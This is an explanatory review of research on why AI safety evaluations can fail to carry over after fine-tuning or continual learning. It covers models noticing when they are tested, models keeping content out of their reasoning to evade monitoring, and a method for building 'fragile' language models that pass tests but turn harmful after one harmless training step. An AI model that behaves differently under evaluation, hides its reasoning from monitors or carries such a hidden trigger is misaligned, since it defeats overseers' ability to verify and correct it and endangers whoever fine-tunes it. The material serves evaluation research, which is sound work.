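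The problem is greater in stronger models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The report also describes recent models as better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to. Counting written mentions, as Kaplan did, may therefore underestimate recognition in such models.

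The 96% figure measures how often the thought of being tested occurs, not how much it changes the answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little indication of the size or direction of that effect. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. For a model that deliberately hides drift, Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and adding internal readings, but tested neither defence.

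## What tests before an update can promise about the model after it

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a behavioural test with none of these weaknesses guarantees nothing about a model after a single training step on harmless data. The proof covers a test that the model never recognises, that is scored without mistakes, and that includes every question anyone could ask. A company that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it therefore can't assume that the earlier results still apply.

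Their proof shows that a dangerous model can exist, but it doesn't establish how likely developers are to produce one by accident. Investigating that requires studies of ordinary fine-tuning, which find changes that are less dramatic but hard to predict.

### Two networks that give the same answers

Bakman and colleagues start from a set O of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of a request x and an answer y that the model must not give, such as a question about bombs and working instructions. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. To define alignment that survives an update, they take one step of gradient descent on a dataset V,

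θ₊ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

and require the new model to avoid every forbidden pair too, whatever the step size α. That is a strict requirement, because a large enough step can break almost any model. But the proof doesn't exploit the strictness, since it works for any single step size fixed in advance.

It uses two layers with no nonlinear operation between them, so that f(x) = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A,

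W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

Replacing W₂ by W₂A⁻¹ and W₁ by AW₁ therefore gives a twin whose output is identical for every input, and no number of questions can tell the two apart. Training can. The gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix, so the same example changes the twins' behaviour differently. Let eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on training example i, and let x̄ = Σ eᵢxᵢ. With squared loss and step size η, the twin's output for a forbidden request x₀ becomes

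f(x₀) − η [ (x̄ · x₀) ‖W₂A⁻¹‖² + (AW₁x̄) · (AW₁x₀) ] + η² f(x̄)(x̄ · x₀)

Only the bracket depends on A. Bakman and colleagues show that A can give it the value needed to turn the output for x₀ into a chosen bad answer. The conditions are mild: the model must make some error on the training data, x̄ must not be perpendicular to x₀, and the hidden activations of x̄ and x₀ must not lie on one line. If the hidden layer has more than m + 1 units, a similar argument works for m bad answers at once, so wider layers can hide more bad answers.

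An example needs only two hidden units. The output is a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score is positive. W₁ is the identity matrix and W₂ is (0, 1), so the score equals the second coordinate. A harmful request lies at (1, 1), and a harmless training example lies at (1, 0) with a target of −0.5. For the twin, A has the rows (1, 38) and (0, 1). Both models then take one step of size 0.1 on the harmless example.

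| | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation, harmful request | (1, 1) | (39, 1) |
| Refusal score before, harmful request | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score before → after, harmless example | 0 → −0.1 | 0 → −0.1 |
| Refusal score after, harmful request | 0.9 | −1.0 |

Before the step, the first hidden coordinate has an output weight of zero in both models. The step changes that weight to −0.05. This barely affects the original model, where the harmful request has a first coordinate of 1. In the twin, that coordinate is 39, so the same weight is enough to reverse the refusal. Both models learn the harmless example equally well.

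The matrix A must fit the training data and the chosen bad answer, so a twin built to fail after one update won't necessarily fail after a different one.

### Would looking inside help?

A linear probe on the hidden layer would not expose the twin. If a probe scores the original's activation h as w · h + b, then a probe with coefficients (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and the same b gives the twin's activation Ah the same score. Linear probes can therefore reach the same accuracy on both models. This means that refitting the probe, which recovered nearly all the lost AUC in Duan's experiments, can't distinguish the safe model from the fragile one. This is a deduction from the construction, not an experiment that Bakman and colleagues ran.

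Measures based on distance do change, but not necessarily in a useful way. Suppose harmless requests form a round cloud around (1, 0) and harmful ones around (1, 1), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates. The twin stretches the clouds and moves their centres apart, which doubles the squared distance relative to the spread. The Alignment Quality Index would also double, so the fragile twin would look better aligned.

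An update does distinguish the twins. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model, train the copy on the planned data and repeat the tests. In the example, one training step is enough to show which twin is which.

### Language models built to fail

To test the idea in real language models, Bakman and colleagues trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They did not use the matrix construction. Instead they minimised a loss with two parts:

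loss = L(θ; good answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless batch); bad answers)

The first part rewards good behaviour now, and the second rewards bad behaviour after one training step on a batch of 32 Alpaca examples. For safety, the bad answers complied with harmful requests. For honesty, they were deliberately false answers to trivia questions. For privacy, they were facts about fictitious authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten.

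The table shows results before and after a single step of size 0.0001. Llama Guard 3 8B judged which answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, were safe.

| Model | Data for the step | Safe answers, AdvBench | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Score on facts to be forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | None | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| | Alpaca, training batch | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
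| Llama, fragile | None | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| | Alpaca, training batch | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| | Alpaca, other examples | 9.4% | 8.1% | 100% |
| | Dolly | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| | GSM8K | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Mistral, original | None | 85.2% | 63.5% | 12.5% |
| | Alpaca, training batch | 80.9% | 67.2% | 15.0% |
| Mistral, fragile | None | 94.8% | 61.4% | 0% |
| | Alpaca, training batch | 4.4% | 12.6% | 100% |
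| | Alpaca, other examples | 23.2% | 14.1% | 100% |
| | Dolly | 8.0% | 18.5% | 17.5% |
| | GSM8K | 85.3% | 52.8% | 0% |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral model gave safe answers to AdvBench more often than the original did. A company choosing between the two on that benchmark would have picked the fragile model, which failed after the step. The privacy scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test had only about 40 questions, but changes from 0% to 100% are unlikely to be due to chance.

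A trial update can show how a model responds to that update and perhaps to similar ones. The trigger carried over to other Alpaca examples and mostly to Dolly, another collection of general instructions, but it largely failed with the maths problems in GSM8K. A tester who tried a step on GSM8K would therefore have passed the fragile Llama model, and the first customer to train it on Alpaca would have disabled its refusals.

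The trick also depended on the step size. It worked as well with steps of 0.001 as with 0.0001, but at 0.00001 the training failed. The resulting Llama model gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the AdvBench prompts before any update, so an ordinary test would have caught it.

Bakman and colleagues also measured how much can be hidden in a model. They trained LoRA additions of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 to conceal random sequences, to which the model had to assign a probability of at most 0.1 before the step and at least 0.9 after it. The number of sequences that could be hidden grew roughly in proportion to the rank. This fits their theorem, and they present it as evidence that more can be hidden in larger models. But the experiment varied the number of trainable weights in one 3-billion-parameter model, not the size of the model.

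All the fragile models were deliberately built to fail. Bakman and colleagues state that they are not claiming such behaviour is common in normal training, and they leave open how often it occurs naturally. Their unmodified Llama model hardly changed after one step on any of the datasets. The more immediate risk is that someone could deliberately publish a fragile model for others to fine-tune. Bakman and colleagues cite Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who study the same kind of training as an attack.

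The trained models may also be easier to detect than the theorem implies, because they do not exactly match the originals. A broad enough test might find a question on which a fragile model already misbehaves. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker can add any known benchmark to the examples of good behaviour. This reply is convincing for public benchmarks but less so for tests the attacker has never seen. The deduction about probes does not extend to these models either, because their activations may differ from the originals' in ways a probe could detect.

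### A hundred ordinary fine-tunes

The broadest evidence on models that nobody designed to fail comes from *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, and compared fine-tuned versions with their base models. Safety changes after harmless fine-tuning were large and varied widely between models. Many models improved on some safety benchmarks and got worse on others.

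Khan and colleagues conclude that tests of a base model cannot replace tests of its fine-tuned versions. The safer of two models before fine-tuning can even be the less safe one afterward. This happened when fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples disabled refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The version with 256 extra safety examples was safer than the released version before the fine-tuning but less safe after it.

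Knowing that an update is medical is also not enough to predict whether it will make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their base models and found no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. For MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size.

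Fine-tuning a model on even routine customer-service data can make it much less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained open chat models with up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. The average rate of strong refusals on SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained personal data.

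One possible reason for such uneven results is that harmless datasets differ in whether they teach a model to stop refusing. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tests this by adding alarming keywords to harmless instructions, so that the original model tends to refuse them, and keeping the original helpful answers as training targets. Models trained on the altered instructions went on to comply with harmful requests, whereas the unaltered instructions preserved refusals. (The "offset" in the title is a learned tendency not to refuse, and not a sideways shift of activations.)

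If this explanation is right, a developer could run the original model on the training prompts and count how many it refuses even though the dataset contains answers to them. Medical and legal data might include many such prompts, such as questions about fatal doses. But this can't be the full explanation, because training on unaltered Alpaca and Dolly weakened refusals in several other experiments.

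Benchmarks also disagree for more mundane reasons. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of safety benchmark and evaluator can change conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety prompts incoherently, and automatic judges graded those answers unreliably. A developer who counts every non-harmful answer as safe could therefore mistake an incoherent model for a cautious one.

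The effect of an update on safety also varies by language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained on harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings, depending on the training language and the test language. General ability scores did not track these changes, so a model can pass its usual quality checks and an English safety test and still be unsafe in another language.

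Testing the updated model once may not be enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* recommends repeating the fine-tuning, the generation of answers and the grading, because small changes in set-up can alter the result. A company that deploys one particular checkpoint has less need to repeat the fine-tuning, because repeating the answers and grading is enough to show how that checkpoint behaves. Repeating the fine-tuning matters when the company wants to approve a procedure and reuse it without testing every model it produces.

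### Do losses add up over several updates?

A company may train the same model on medical data this year and legal data the next. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical questions, legal reasoning and code, in that order, using 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score is the average of the refusal rate on harmful requests, a truthfulness score, and 100 minus a bias score. Over the three updates, Llama's score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 and Mistral-7B-Instruct's fell from 88.7 to 39.2.

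Guo, Wu and Yiu describe this erosion as cumulative, but a total over three updates doesn't show how much each one contributed, and a single update could account for most of it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found weaker refusals after three ordinary tasks in a row.

The absolute scores should be read with some caution because they are not comparable with other published results. To average 91.4, Llama-2 must have scored at least 74.2 on truthfulness, even if it refused every harmful request and showed no bias. Meta reported a score of about 57% for the model on the same truthfulness benchmark, TruthfulQA. Guo, Wu and Yiu may have scored it differently.

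Their method, SafeAnchor, raised the final score to 85.2 for Llama-2 but lowered performance on the new tasks by 1.3 points. It estimates which directions in the LoRA weights matter most for safety and removes most of each update's component along them. After every stage, it also tests the model on 200 held-out harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original value, SafeAnchor trains the model for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety and task data to try to restore it. This extra training was needed after only three of 15 updates, so most of the benefit probably came from constraining the updates.

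The check compares each model with the original, not with its immediate predecessor. This matters because if each update were allowed to lose 5% relative to the previous model, a model could pass ten checks in a row and keep only 60% of its original refusal rate (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). The check took about five minutes per update, or roughly 3% of the total running time for three updates.

A model may not lose safety evenly across updates. Peng and colleagues described in 2024 a "safety basin" around aligned models, a region of weight space in which the model stays safe. When researchers move the weights in a random direction, safety holds for some distance and then collapses abruptly. Several updates could each move a model towards the edge of the basin with little visible effect, and the next could push it out. An average over three benchmarks and five training runs, like the SafeAnchor score,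 would smooth out such a collapse.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured how fine-tuning changes the size of the basin. To compute their score, VISAGE, they moved the model's weights by different amounts in 100 random directions and averaged 100% minus the attack success rate over the resulting copies, leaving out total failures. They trained on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, selected by gradient length, which measures how strongly each example pulls on the weights.

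| Model | Examples | VISAGE | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| | Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| | Random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| | Large gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| | Medium gradients | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| | Random | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| | Large gradients | 48.9 | 15.1% |

The Llama model trained on medium gradients still resisted about 95% of attacks, but its score had already fallen by 8.4 points. The score therefore seems to estimate how much more change a model can tolerate, which ordinary tests do not. A serious weakness is that a wide basin in random directions may be a poor guide to the effect of the next fine-tuning run. Springer and colleagues' argument implies that random directions mostly miss the few that matter for safety, while training can curve into them. Measuring the score also takes a lot of computation,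 because every displaced copy has to answer harmful requests.

Bach and colleagues then trained models on four tasks in sequence. With medium-gradient examples, attack success ended at 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.8% and 4.9% after Dolly alone. The tasks were different, so this only suggests that safety losses accumulate. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, selecting medium-gradient examples reduced the final rate from 16.6% to 6.0%. Selecting the smallest gradients reduced it to 3.0% but lowered task performance by 1.8 points. A developer can apparently slow the losses considerably by choosing the training data, without adding safety examples.

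### Models that learn from their users

Every check discussed so far assumes that training stops before the model is used. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes today's sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the weights makes an evaluation valid because users receive the same model that the evaluators tested. In continual learning, the weights keep changing in response to users, so no fixed model exists.

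The analysis describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from accepted and rejected suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons, such as authorised security testing. If the assistant learns to satisfy them, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. This thought experiment resembles the training in *Safety Offset Learning*, where a model repeatedly learned to answer harmless requests that it would have refused.

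As of January 2026, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still some way off, according to the Initiative's analysis. The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks depend heavily on the kind of learning, and are much more severe when updates are hard to interpret and can move the model arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. An assistant that only adds readable notes to a file is easier to inspect than one that changes its weights.

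One of the Initiative's proposals is a drift bound, a limit on how far a deployed model may move from its evaluated state before someone has to test it again. The difficulty is choosing how to measure that movement. In the two-unit example above, the original and its twin undergo the same change in weights but only the twin stops refusing, so a limit on distance in weight space would treat them alike. A limit on behaviour, such as SafeAnchor's tolerance of a 5% fall in refusals, would distinguish them if the test included the affected requests.

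Behavioural checks also have to finish before the next update. If a model updated every hour, a five-minute check like SafeAnchor's would occupy comparable hardware about 8% of the time, which is practical. If it updated after every conversation, testing each version would be impossible. The model might also learn from the tests, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns, and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Evaluators would then have to keep test conversations out of the training data and replace the questions regularly.

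The Initiative hopes eventually to monitor the model's internal structure. If researchers knew which 50 features implement refusal, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps detect decay before the model's answers changed. The Initiative acknowledges that suitable tools do not yet exist. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, training with supplied refusals made Llama-3 refuse more reliably, but its refusals then hardly depended on its refusal direction. A monitor that tracked only that direction might have indicated that refusal was failing when it had probably come to depend on other parts of the model.
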